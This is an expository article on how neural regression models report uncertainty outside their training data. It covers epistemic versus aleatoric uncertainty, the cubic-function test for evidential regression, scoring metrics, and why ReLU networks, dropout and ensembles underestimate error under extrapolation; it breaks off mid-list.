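# Uncertainty of neural regression models outside their training data

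## What a regression model should report where it has no data

A regression model predicts a continuous quantity, such as a price or a temperature, from one or more inputs. A developer collects examples with known outputs and fits a function to them. In a neural network, that function is a series of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear step between them, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the known ones.

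A neural regression model outputs a number for any input. Suppose that a network has learned house prices from homes of 50 to 200 square metres. If someone enters 2,000 square metres, it still returns a price in the same format, and a plain network outputs nothing else that could mark the case as unusual. The training loss, the quantity that training reduces, contains only terms for the training examples, so it does not directly constrain the function elsewhere. The 2,000-square-metre house lies outside the training range, the region from which the training examples came. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if the process behind the training data would rarely or never produce it.

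One remedy is to have the network output a probability distribution instead of a single number. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Valdenegro-Toro (2026), gives a typical example in which a model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation learns a sine wave from examples only between −π and π. Outside that range, the predictions diverge from the true curve and the standard deviation grows. Users can recognize this growth as a warning only if they know the model's usual standard deviation. For example, 0.3 is alarming if the values are usually near 0.05.

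Evidential regression trains one network to give a prediction and its uncertainty in a single pass. People hope its uncertainty will grow in the same way outside the training data, and they often check this with the cubic test, in which a network learns y = x³ from a limited range of x. Deciding what counts as a good result on this test is harder than it looks from the plot.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

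Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome itself, which can make a prediction miss, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. In Valdenegro-Toro's example of measuring a table with a ruler, each reading differs a little from the last, and the hundredth is as noisy as the first. The noise may be the same size everywhere or depend on the input, as with distance sensors whose error grows with range.

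A prediction can also be wrong because the model has not learned the right function. Uncertainty from this source is called epistemic, and more data or a better model could reduce it. This is the kind of uncertainty that should increase outside the training range.

Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty call for different remedies. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL*, a paper on calibrating classifiers, that more training examples lower epistemic uncertainty and do not change aleatoric uncertainty, while recording more features of each example lowers aleatoric uncertainty on average and typically raises epistemic uncertainty. Their example is a model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Some houses with the same price and floor area sell in that time and others don't, which looks like noise until someone adds the location.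 The border between the two kinds of uncertainty therefore depends on the model's inputs.

The usual way to put numbers on them starts from several models, all plausible given the same data. Write θ for the weights of one such model, D for the training data and y for the outcome at input x. Each model gives a mean and a noise variance, and the law of total variance, which Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, use to separate the two kinds, splits the whole:

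Var(y | x, D) = E_θ[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var_θ(E[y | x, θ])

The first term is the mean of the predicted variances and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance of the predicted means and represents epistemic uncertainty.

If five models predict 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 for the same input, their mean prediction is 14 and the variance of their predictions is (16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16) / 5 = 8. If each model also estimates a noise variance of 9, the total variance is 8 + 9 = 17. Under a normal distribution, the 95% interval runs from about 5.9 to 22.1, compared with 8.1 to 19.9 for the noise alone.

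The epistemic variance measures only how much the models' predictions differ. If all five models predict 14 at an input far from the training data where the true value is 40, the epistemic variance there is zero. Haußmann and colleagues name four sources of epistemic uncertainty: variation between training runs, which data happened to be available, a model class that cannot represent the truth, and a change in conditions between training and use. Refitting can reveal the first two, but every refit is subject to the limits of the same model class. Haußmann and colleagues also note that whether an uncertainty estimate rises after a change in conditions depends on the method.

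### Assumptions fill the space that data leave

Infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of points, and they differ elsewhere. The data can't determine which of these functions is right, so the choice has to rest on additional assumptions. Those assumptions also determine how much uncertainty remains.

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) uses a thought experiment to show that a model can be right to have no epistemic uncertainty far from its data. Suppose that only two functions, g and h, are possible, and that they differ at every input. The data come from g, in a bounded region. Enough observations there rule out h, which leaves no epistemic uncertainty anywhere, even a thousand units from the nearest example. This conclusion is sound for anyone who accepts that the truth is either g or h.

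Bayesian neural networks hold a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed set. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which specifies which functions are plausible before any data arrive, and narrows it using the observations. D'Angelo and Henning argued that this yields high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs only if the prior contains functions that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Many researchers had assumed that Bayesian inference, done properly, would be enough by itself.

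A Gaussian process with a suitable prior shows the behaviour that people usually want. It is a statistical model of functions, and its main ingredient is a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs go together. The common RBF kernel makes this depend on distance alone:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²)

Here l is the length scale, roughly the distance over which one observation bears on another. For a new input x\*, the variance of the function's value is

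σ\*² = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k\*

where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, k\* those between the training inputs and x\*, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the noise variance. The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is what the data take away.

With a single noiseless training point, the variance formula becomes 1 − exp(−d²/l²), where d is the distance from that point and l is the length scale. The variance is 0 at the point, 0.22 at half a length scale, 0.63 at one length scale and 0.98 at two. Beyond that it stays near 1, the prior variance. The predicted value returns to the prior mean, usually zero, as d increases.

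The variance formula does not use the training outputs. With the kernel and noise level fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the training inputs lie, so a nearly flat function and a rapidly varying one get the same band if they are sampled at the same inputs. The kernel determines the height at which the band levels off and how quickly it gets there. Other kernels may not produce this pattern. D'Angelo and Henning found that kernels equivalent to infinitely wide networks of common designs gave uncertainties that did not reflect where the data lay.

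### Whether farther should mean less certain

Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues (2022), in *NOMU*, turned the usual wish into a list. They worked with few training points and no noise, so that all uncertainty was epistemic, and asked five things of any estimate:

- It is never negative.
- It is zero at a training input, where the noiseless answer is on record.
- It grows with distance from the training inputs, and it also rises in the gaps between them.
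- The distance gives most weight to the features that matter for the prediction. In a model of facial expressions, a new background colour should add little uncertainty and a very different mouth should add a lot.
- It vanishes as the number of training points grows without limit, wherever the data source produces inputs.

The first demand holds by definition, and the second has been proved for every prior that does not contradict the data. The third has no such proof. *NOMU* (2021), the longer preprint, states in its appendix that both the measure of distance and how fast uncertainty grows with distance depend on prior belief, and that it is describing what most reasonable generic priors have in common. For example, a photograph of a cat and the same photograph moved ten pixels to the side can be far apart when compared pixel by pixel, yet nobody should be much less sure of the second. The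 Gaussian process with an RBF kernel meets the second and third demands but fails the fourth, because its fixed kernel treats all directions alike.

Even on a single axis, an input can be far from the data in two ways. It can lie beyond the outer edge of the training inputs, where prediction is called extrapolation, or in a gap with data on both sides. With two noiseless training points at −1 and 1, the inputs 0 and 2 are each one unit from the nearest point, so a nearest-point measure gives them the same score. A measure of how far an input lies outside the whole interval is zero everywhere in the gap. The preprint rejects both measures. The Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 gives a variance of 0.35 at 0 and 0.63 at 2, because the input in the gap has a training point on each side. If the gap widens to many length scales, its middle becomes as uncertain as the far outside. A method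 can therefore pass a test at the edges and still be far too confident in the middle, so the two cases need separate checks.

A model should also be nearly certain about its predictions for some inputs far from all data. In the JUCAL paper, Heiss and colleagues imagine records of an electronic component at temperatures from 10 to 120 °C, in which every component above 100 °C failed. At 500 °C, far outside the training range, the component will almost certainly fail. The same holds for continuous outcomes. An engineer who knows that the target is a straight line can estimate its slope inside the training range and extend the line with a narrow uncertainty band.

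Both cases rely on knowledge from outside the data. Without it, according to JUCAL, we should expect higher epistemic uncertainty far from the training data. Where a plain trend continues up to the edge of the data, JUCAL favours an intermediate level of uncertainty, since trends often continue but sometimes do not. Uncertainty that grows with distance from the data is thus a reasonable default for a general-purpose network with no knowledge of the problem. A test that penalises a model for confidence outside the training range assumes this default, and its designers ought to say so.

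### Ranking inputs and covering the truth

A regression model can report more uncertainty outside its training data than inside and still report far too little. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.1 inside the training range and 0.2 outside, where its errors reach 50. The model ranks every unfamiliar input as more uncertain than every familiar one, but an interval of a few tenths around a prediction that is wrong by 50 misses the true value. Relative flagging here means ranking unfamiliar inputs as more uncertain, and absolute flagging means giving intervals that contain the true value. A model with a standard deviation of 100 everywhere would achieve absolute flagging but not relative flagging, because its uncertainty would be the same for every input.

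Showing which predictions are more uncertain than others is easier than giving intervals of the right width. Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues treated the uncertainty estimates of every method they compared, including their own, as relative, and multiplied them by a constant to get intervals. For the intervals to contain the same share of true values, deep ensembles (several networks trained from different random starts) typically needed a constant about ten times as large as the other methods did. Developers normally choose this constant using data similar to the training data, so it may not suit other inputs.

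AUROC measures relative flagging. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It doesn't measure absolute flagging, because multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged. Coverage, the share of true outcomes that fall inside the predicted intervals, does measure absolute flagging, and for 95% intervals it should be close to 95%. Widening every interval can also raise coverage, so it should be reported with the interval width.

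Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the outcome that occurred, and lower is better. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ it is

(y − μ)² / 2σ² + ln σ + ½ ln 2π

For the five models above, with mean 14 and variance 17, an outcome of 20 gives a penalty of 3.39. Leaving out the epistemic part would reduce the variance to 9 and raise the penalty to 4.02. If the outcome is 14, the narrower forecast does better, with a penalty of 2.02 against 2.34. The score thus penalises forecasts that are too narrow or too wide, but a single average over many inputs can hide which inputs have poor forecasts.

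All these numbers vary with the random seed, which determines random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Training with the same data and code but another seed gives a different network, which may make quite different predictions where there is no training data. A plot from one seed is therefore weak evidence. Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues repeated each of their one-dimensional tests 500 times, with fresh training points each time.

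In a toy regression, Haußmann and colleagues compared a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network, an ensemble with a penalty that pushes its members apart, and conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set the width of a network's intervals. Inside the training range, the four methods had similar bands and nearly the intended coverage. Outside it, the bands differed visibly, and once the researchers counted points from there, every method's coverage clearly missed its target. The experiment used one simple function, so it gives no failure rate, but even the Gaussian process, the usual example of good behaviour, failed.

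The uncertainty score a regression model should report outside its training data depends on how the score will be used. A hospital may want a model to pass doubtful cases to a physician, which requires only a good ranking and a sensible threshold. A laboratory choosing its next experiment needs a ranking by epistemic uncertainty, since repeating a measurement that is merely noisy teaches little. Bayesian optimisation, a search for the best setting of an expensive process, commonly tries next the input with the highest value of prediction plus a multiple of the uncertainty. The scale of the uncertainty therefore matters as well as the order, and if the uncertainty does not shrink at the training points, the procedure can propose the same trial again and again. An engineer who sets a load limit from the lower end of an interval needs that interval to be wide enough, which a correct ranking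 does not guarantee.

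## Running the cubic-function test

In the usual form of the cubic test, researchers train a network on noisy samples of y = x³ with x between −4 and 4, then inspect its predictions and uncertainty out to about ±6. With one input and one output, the whole result fits on one plot, and the correct answer is known at every x. The test also runs quickly. The code in *Deep Evidential Regression on a Toy Example*, a tutorial for the Python library TorchUncertainty, trains an evidential network and plots the result in about eight seconds.

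The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw inputs at random between −4 and 4, cube them and add random noise.
2. Train the network on these pairs.
3. Predict at evenly spaced inputs over a wider range, such as −6 to 6, and record the uncertainty at each.
4. Plot the predictions with a band of a few standard deviations around them, along with the true curve.
5. Score the predictions and the bands, separately inside and outside the training range.

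Researchers often stop after step 4. They have also made quite different choices at the other steps since the test first appeared.

### From exact inference to a plot

Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015) ran the test in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* to check their fast, approximate method for training Bayesian neural networks. The method keeps a normal distribution for every weight. It computes the mean and variance of each layer's output in turn, treats that output as normally distributed, and then uses gradients to update the mean and variance of every weight. These simplifications save time but may distort the uncertainty, so Hernández-Lobato and Adams needed a more exact method for comparison.

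They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), an algorithm that draws complete sets of weights at random, with sets that are more plausible given the prior and the data drawn more often. With enough draws, the spread of the resulting predictions approaches the exact Bayesian answer. HMC can perform poorly on large data sets, so a small problem suited it.

"Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks" draws 20 inputs uniformly from −4 to 4, adds noise from N(0, 9) to their cubes, and fits a network with one hidden layer of 100 units for 40 epochs, or passes through the data. It also trains networks with ordinary backpropagation and with variational inference, an older approximation. For each method, it plots the mean prediction with a band of ±3 standard deviations, and it does the same for 30,000 draws from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Probabilistic backpropagation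 and ordinary backpropagation came much closer to the HMC result than variational inference did.

The experiment used the HMC result as ground truth, so a band could be wrong because it was too wide, even if it covered the true curve, x³. But the comparison holds only for one network and one prior. If the prior is poor, exact inference can produce a band that misses the true curve, and an approximation that reproduces that band would still pass.

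In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) kept the 20 examples and the network but left out HMC. In their plots, "ground truth" means the curve x³. They compared four ways of producing an uncertainty band and judged by eye that an ensemble of five networks helped, especially far from the training data.

Dropping the HMC comparison changed what the test measures. The true curve shows how wrong a prediction is, but not how uncertain the model should have been. HMC had provided a reference for that uncertainty, at least for one prior. Without it, any band that widens enough outside the training range to include the curve looks like a success.

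Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, used this looser version to present evidential regression, and later work on that method has mostly followed them. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, repeated the experiment to find out why the method works. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression*, used it to compare the original training loss with a modified one. The setup changed along the way:

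| Source | Training examples | Noise as written | Range examined | Hidden layers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernández-Lobato and Adams | 20 | N(0, 9) | beyond ±4 | 1 of 100 units | 40 epochs |
| Lakshminarayanan and colleagues | 20 | N(0, 3²) | beyond ±4 | 1 of 100 units | Adam, learning rate 0.1 |
| Amini and colleagues | not stated | N(0, 3) | −6 to 6 | 3 of 100 units | Adam, 0.005; 5,000 updates on batches of 128 |
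| Meinert and colleagues | 1,000 | N(0, σ² = 9) | −7 to 7 | shallow | Adam, 0.0005; 500 epochs |
| Ye and colleagues | not stated | N(0, 3) | −6 to −4 and 4 to 6 | 3 of 100 units | Adam, 0.005; batches of 128, to convergence |

Amini and colleagues describe their problem as identical to the two earlier ones, but they write the noise differently and use a deeper network. If one paper's uncertainty band is wider than another's, the cause may therefore be the method, the network, the training or the data. A fair comparison has to run every method on the same samples with comparable networks.

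### Drawing the data

The number of training inputs affects how uncertain a model should be inside the training range. With 20 inputs, the gaps average about 0.4 and the largest input averages about 3.6, where the cubic is about 47, compared with 64 at the edge of the range. The data end at a different place in each draw, somewhat short of the edge, so a good model should be visibly uncertain near the ends as well as between the points. With 1,000 inputs, the gaps nearly vanish, and epistemic uncertainty inside the range should be close to zero. The larger sample gives a sharper contrast between inside and outside the range, while the smaller one also tests the model between data points.

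The noise is written as N(0, 3), but it is unclear whether the 3 is a variance or a standard deviation. Statisticians usually put the variance second, which would make the standard deviation √3, or about 1.73. Many programming functions take the standard deviation second, which would make it 3. Amini and colleagues put the variance second in their formulas, so 1.73 is more likely.

The other evidence favours a standard deviation of 3. Hernández-Lobato and Adams define their noise by its variance, so their 9 means a standard deviation of 3. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues write 3², and Amini and colleagues say they use the same problem. Meinert and colleagues also used a variance of 9 when they repeated the experiment. *Evidential Regression Model*, a notebook for another Python library, probly, follows the same setup, and its code passes 3 as the standard deviation when it draws the noise.

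The TorchUncertainty tutorial also provides a rough check on the noise variance. Its network has a mean squared error of 9.70 on 300 new examples. Even a network that had learned x³ perfectly would have an error close to the noise variance, because the noise can't be predicted. An error of 9.70 is therefore about what a good fit would give if the variance were 9. If the variance were 3, most of the error would have to come from a poor fit.

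Whether 3 is the variance or the standard deviation of the noise matters when someone checks a model's aleatoric uncertainty against the known noise. If 3 is the variance, a model that correctly reports a standard deviation of 1.73 would look badly overconfident to a researcher who expects 3. Anyone publishing a cubic test can avoid the problem by writing "standard deviation 3".

Under either reading, the noise is small compared with the signal. For inputs spread uniformly from −4 to 4, the mean of x³ is zero, so its variance is the mean of x⁶:

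Var(x³) = 4⁶ / 7 ≈ 585

The standard deviation of the signal is therefore about 24. Noise with a variance of 9 amounts to about 1.5% of the signal variance, and noise with a variance of 3 to about 0.5%.

These are averages over the whole range, and the balance varies within it. Between about −1.44 and 1.44, the curve stays within 3 units of zero. About 36% of the training inputs fall there, and with a noise standard deviation of 3, their outputs look like scatter around a nearly flat line. Near x = 4, the curve has a slope of 48, so noise of one standard deviation shifts a point only as much as an error of about 0.06 in x would. A network that is slightly off at the ends can therefore easily make errors larger than the noise. If it misses the curve by 3 units somewhere, the squared errors there average 18 instead of 9, and a model that estimates its noise from its errors will overestimate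 it.

### Training the network

The network's behaviour beyond ±4 depends on its design, its initial weights and how long it trains. Amini and colleagues made 5,000 updates on batches of 128 examples, while the TorchUncertainty tutorial makes 400 updates on batches of up to 64. The tutorial's developers raised the learning rate to 0.004 to save time. Two such runs can fit the training data about equally well but make different predictions outside its range.

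Developers often standardise the targets before training by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, then convert the predictions back. In the cubic test, this divides the targets by about 24, so noise with a standard deviation of 3 becomes noise with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Standardising makes training easier for most networks, because the weights no longer have to grow from their initial values to produce outputs of ±64.

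Standardising the targets also changes the effect of other settings. Evidential regression uses a penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with the prediction error. Standardising the targets makes this penalty about 24 times smaller, while the rest of the loss shifts only by a constant once the network's outputs adjust to the new scale. A λ of 0.01 on raw targets therefore corresponds to about 0.24 on standardised ones. A researcher who uses 0.01 on standardised targets applies a much weaker penalty, which can matter a great deal because Amini and colleagues found that the uncertainty outside the training range fell towards zero as they lowered λ.

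The last choice is how often to repeat the run. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks from different initial weights and found some variation, but the general pattern held. A researcher also has to redraw the inputs and the noise to find out how much the result depends on the particular examples. This matters more with 20 examples than with 1,000, because a single large error near the edge of a small sample can tilt the whole fitted curve beyond that edge.

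### Predicting and plotting over a wider range

A wider range makes the test much harder because a cubic grows so fast. The true value is 64 at x = 4, 216 at x = 6 and 343 at x = 7. If a network has learned the curve well and continues beyond x = 4 as a straight line with the curve's slope at that point, it will predict 160 at x = 6, which is 56 too low. A band of ±3 standard deviations then needs a standard deviation of at least 19 to reach the curve. At x = 7 the prediction is 135 too low, and the standard deviation has to be at least 45. A model that reports a standard deviation of 20 at both inputs would pass at x = 6 and fail at x = 7.

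If a model separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, the researcher also has to choose whether to plot either one or their total. Amini and colleagues plotted the two separately, which lets readers see whether epistemic uncertainty grows outside the training data. A plot of the total can look good because the network's noise estimate happens to increase outside the data, where it has no examples to learn the noise from.

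The number of standard deviations the band covers is a presentation choice, but it strongly affects the impression the plot gives. For the same model, a band of ±3 standard deviations is nine times as wide as a band of ±⅓. The axis limits can also mislead. In the TorchUncertainty tutorial, the horizontal axis runs from −7 to 7, but the vertical axis stops at ±150. The true curve leaves the plot at about x = 5.3, so over more than half of the region outside the training range, readers can't see whether the band reaches the curve. The tutorial also draws its outermost band at ±4 standard deviations, so its plot is not directly comparable with one drawn at ±3.

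### Scoring the result

Inside the training range, the best possible scores are known. With a noise standard deviation of 3, a model that has learned both the curve and the noise exactly has a root mean squared error of about 3 and an average negative log-likelihood of about 2.52. The tutorial's network scores well, with 3.11 and 2.61, but these scores come from new examples of the same kind as the training data, so they don't measure how well the model does further out. A reader who sees them above the wide plot could easily mistake them for evidence about the whole plotted range.

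Anyone can compute the same quantities outside the training range, because the true function is known at every x. Results from the two regions need to be kept separate, because errors outside the range can be dozens of times larger than the noise. These errors dominate any average over the whole grid, so the average depends mainly on where the grid stops. One third of the points on an even grid from −6 to 6 lie outside the training range, compared with 43% on a grid from −7 to 7.

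Measuring coverage also requires deciding what the band should contain, which depends on the type of uncertainty. A band of ±3 standard deviations of total uncertainty should contain about 99.7% of new noisy outcomes if the errors follow a normal distribution. An epistemic band should contain the curve x³ itself, and it may well be narrower than the scatter of the data. Checking it against noisy points would make a good model look overconfident inside the training range.

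Ye and colleagues apply a stricter standard, requiring the band to exactly cover the distance between the prediction and the truth. This is a form of absolute flagging, but it is too strict if taken literally. A standard deviation describes the typical size of an error, so even a well-calibrated model will make some errors that are larger and some that are smaller. The paper's test inputs all lie outside the training range. These inputs can test whether the band is wide enough there, but a ranking score such as AUROC would also need test points inside the range.

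### Recent versions

Two papers from 2026 have adapted the test. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, propose a network that splits its output into a size and a direction. Training pushes the direction vector towards a length of 1, and the network's uncertainty comes from how far the length is from 1. For a single-valued target such as x³, they duplicate the value to get the two dimensions the method needs.

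Choi and colleagues trained on x between −4 and 4 but added noise only between −2 and 2, where its standard deviation rises from 0 to 20. This puts the two kinds of uncertainty in different places, which is useful because the method reports a single score for both. Amini and colleagues had earlier used a cubic with more noise towards the centre for a similar purpose. In Choi and colleagues' plot, the estimated standard deviation closely follows the true noise in the middle, and the bands widen beyond ±4.

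The design makes the second result easier to see. There is no noise between 2 and 4, so the band can be very narrow just before the edge, and even a modest increase beyond it stands out. Choi and colleagues also report that the score may depend on how training goes, since too high a learning rate or too strong a penalty on the length can destabilise it. The plot illustrates the method but does not establish how often it would succeed across training runs.

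*EVINAM* (Schleibaum, Teusch and colleagues, 2026) combines evidential regression with neural additive models, which use a separate network for each input and add up the outputs, so users can see what each input contributes. On the usual one-dimensional cubic, the model's epistemic uncertainty followed much the same pattern as that of a standard evidential network. This is a weak test of the new design, because with one input there is nothing to add up and the two models are nearly the same.

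They therefore built a version with two inputs, in which the output is x₁³ + x₂² plus noise from N(0, 5) and N(0, 1). They call it a two-dimensional cubic, although the second term is a square. The researchers trained both models on 1,000 examples with inputs between −3 and 3 and tested them on 1,000 examples with inputs between −4 and 4. If the test inputs are spread evenly, about 44% have at least one value outside the training range.

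Epistemic uncertainty was lower in the centre and higher at large values of either input, and it depended more on x₁. The stronger dependence is plausible, since the cubic term accounts for more than 90% of the variance of the noiseless signal over the training range. *NOMU* requires, among other things, that distance from the training data affect uncertainty most along the inputs that matter for the prediction, and the uncertainty here at least tends in that direction.

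The researchers scored the predictions with R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. The new model scored 0.921 and the standard evidential network 0.943. The best possible score again depends on whether the 5 in N(0, 5) is a variance or a standard deviation. With evenly spread test inputs and the same noise in the test data, a perfect model would score about 0.99 if 5 and 1 are variances, and about 0.96 if they are standard deviations. R² also pools familiar and unfamiliar inputs and doesn't measure how good the uncertainty estimates are, so only the plots provide evidence about the bands.

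## What ordinary networks, dropout and ensembles report outside the training range

Evidential regression is an alternative to several older ways of getting uncertainty from a neural network. Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, still count Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and networks that predict their own noise among the standard tools for regression. These methods all start from the same kind of network and can produce an uncertainty band on the cubic test, but whether the band widens beyond ±4 depends on how each method computes it.

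### Straight lines beyond the last kink

Most networks in these tests use ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum on if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. With a single input x, the output of each unit in the first hidden layer is zero on one side of some point and a sloping line on the other. The network adds up many of these outputs, so its own output consists of straight segments joined at kinks. Beyond the outermost kink, no unit switches on or off, so the output continues as one straight line.

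The last kink could in principle lie far outside the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues studied how soon the predictions become linear in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020). They proved that, for networks with one hidden layer in an idealised limit of infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps, the slope along any direction from the origin approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the distance. They also fitted straight lines to the predictions of ordinary finite networks outside the training range, and R² was always above 0.99.

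That R² is weaker evidence than it seems, because a straight line fitted to x³ itself between 4 and 6 also has an R² of about 0.99. The networks' failure to continue quadratic, cosine or square-root functions beyond the training data is stronger evidence. They did continue linear functions well if the training data covered all directions from the origin. Networks with tanh units, which level off at large inputs, extrapolated well when the target was a tanh function and poorly on other targets.

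On the cubic test, a ReLU network does about as well as anyone could hope if it leaves the training range at the right height and with the right slope. It then follows the tangent to x³ at x = 4, which is 64 + 48(x − 4), and falls short of the truth by

x³ − 64 − 48(x − 4) = (x − 4)²(x + 8)

Suppose an ensemble of such networks agrees exactly at x = 4, and the members' slopes vary around 48 with a standard deviation of 5, or about 10%. The standard deviation of their predictions is then 5(x − 4).

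| x | True value | Tangent | Miss | Reach of a ±3 standard deviation band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 112 | 13 | 15 |
| 6 | 216 | 160 | 56 | 30 |
| 8 | 512 | 256 | 256 | 60 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 352 | 648 | 90 |

The curve lies outside the band from about x = 5.14 onward, because the disagreement between straight lines grows only in proportion to the distance, while the error grows much faster. For the band to reach the curve at x = 10, the slopes would need a standard deviation of 36. The ensemble still ranks the inputs correctly, since its band is six times as wide at 10 as at 5, but the band is too narrow to show how large the error is. The same limit applies to any method that takes its uncertainty from the spread of a set of ReLU networks, including dropout and Bayesian neural networks.

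Real networks can easily do worse than the tangent. If a network's last kink is at x = 3.5 and it matches the curve at 3.5 and 4, its final slope is 42.25, the curve's average slope between those points. Its prediction at x = 6 is then off by 67.5.

### One network, with and without a variance output

A plain network trained on squared error gives only a predicted value for each input. A developer can add an uncertainty band based on the typical size of the training errors, but that band has the same width everywhere.

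A mean-variance network has a second output for the noise variance and trains on the negative log-likelihood (NLL). At each training input, this loss pushes the variance towards the average squared error of the prediction. There are no examples at x = 6, so the loss has no term for the variance there. The second output comes from the same ReLU units as the first, so it also continues as a straight line.

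A variance can't be negative, so developers transform the network's raw output z. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ), plus a tiny minimum. Softplus is close to z when z is large and close to eᶻ when z is very negative. If z rises in a straight line outside the training range, the variance therefore grows in proportion to distance. If z falls in a straight line, the variance shrinks towards that minimum.

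Suppose the predicted variance is 9 at x = 4, which matches noise with a standard deviation of 3. If the raw output rises by 2 per unit of x, the standard deviation is 3.6 at x = 6 and 4.6 at x = 10. If it falls by 2 per unit, the standard deviation is 2.2 at x = 6 and 0.22 at x = 10, where the tangent is off by 648. Some developers have the network output the logarithm of the variance instead. A rise of 1 per unit in that output multiplies the standard deviation by 20 between x = 4 and x = 10. All these networks could fit the training data equally well. Whether the standard deviation rises or falls beyond the edge, and how fast, depends on the slope the raw output happens to have there and on the choice of transformation.

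### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during prediction. The developer runs the same input through the network many times, takes the average as the prediction, and treats the spread as epistemic uncertainty.

For a network with one hidden layer, it is easy to work out the spread. Let cᵢ be the amount that hidden unit i adds to the prediction, and let p be the probability of switching a unit off. With the usual rescaling of the units that stay on, the variance of the prediction is

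p / (1 − p) × Σ cᵢ²

With a dropout rate of p = 0.1 and a prediction of 64, the standard deviation is 6.7 if ten units contribute 6.4 each, and 2.1 if a hundred units contribute 0.64 each. The two networks make the same prediction from the same data, but their uncertainties differ by a factor of about three.

The formula does not contain the distance to the training data or the number of examples. Training can affect the spread only indirectly, by changing the contributions. Duplicating every training example therefore leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, as *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) and earlier work point out.

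Beyond the last kink, each active ReLU unit's contribution changes linearly, so the spread usually grows. On the cubic test, it grows partly because the function gets larger. If the ten units in the example scale up together until the prediction at x = 6 is 160, the standard deviation is 16.9. For the same reason, the band is wide near x = 4, where data are plentiful, and narrow near x = 0.

In the doctoral thesis chapter *Uncertainty Quality*, Gal (2016) trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and had them predict later values. None of the networks reproduced the seasonal cycle. With ReLU units, the uncertainty band from dropout widened with distance from the data, much like that of a Gaussian process. With tanh units it stayed bounded, and Gal plotted it at eight standard deviations to make it visible. On a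 record of solar irradiance with missing stretches, the dropout band also widened in the gaps, but considerably less than the Gaussian process's band.

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found that a dropout network's 95% intervals had roughly the same width near the training data and away from it. They drew 15, 50 or 150 training points from a sine wave added to a quadratic, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3 and none between −0.5 and 0.5. The network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network had narrow intervals near the data and wider ones in the gap and beyond the edges. Four runs of the dropout network with different random seeds gave different predictions, but the interval width was roughly constant in all of them.

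In a version with two inputs, the researchers left a circular hole in the middle of the training data, where the function oscillated. The Gaussian process's variance rose in the hole, while the dropout network's variance stayed constant despite large errors there.

This study gives better evidence about the gap than about the outer edges, because the paper gives two inconsistent accounts of where extrapolation begins. The fits were also rather poor, with a mean squared error averaging 0.384 over 100 seeds. If that refers to the standardised data, the networks left more than a third of the variation unexplained. The dropout network had ReLU units and the Bayesian one tanh units, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout. Gal used far larger networks and looked further from the data, which may explain why the two results differ, but these studies did not vary one factor at a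 time.

Djupskås and colleagues also pooled the predictions of dropout networks trained from different seeds. The pooled band did widen in the gap and outside the data, because the networks disagreed most where they had few examples. Most of the useful signal therefore came from retraining with different seeds, as in a deep ensemble.

### Deep ensembles

In a deep ensemble, each member is normally a mean-variance network. The variance of the members' predicted means is the epistemic part of the total predictive variance. Outside the training range, it depends on the slopes of the members' final linear segments.

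The ensemble members train on the same examples and differ only in their initial weights and the order of the data. They disagree outside the training range partly because their kinks near its edge fall in slightly different places, which gives them different final slopes. They also disagree because of units that output zero for every training example. Training never changes the incoming weights of such a unit, so if it switches on at x = 5, it adds a bend left over from its random initial weights.

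This recipe leaves out the uncertainty that comes from having one particular training sample. If one very noisy example sits near x = 4, all members fit it and tilt the same way, so their disagreement does not reflect the error. Training each member on its own random resample of the data would capture some of this uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made performance worse, which they attribute to each resample containing only about 63% of the distinct examples.

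The four bands that they compared on the cubic test, each of ±3 standard deviations, came from:

- five networks trained on squared error, with the spread of their predictions as the band
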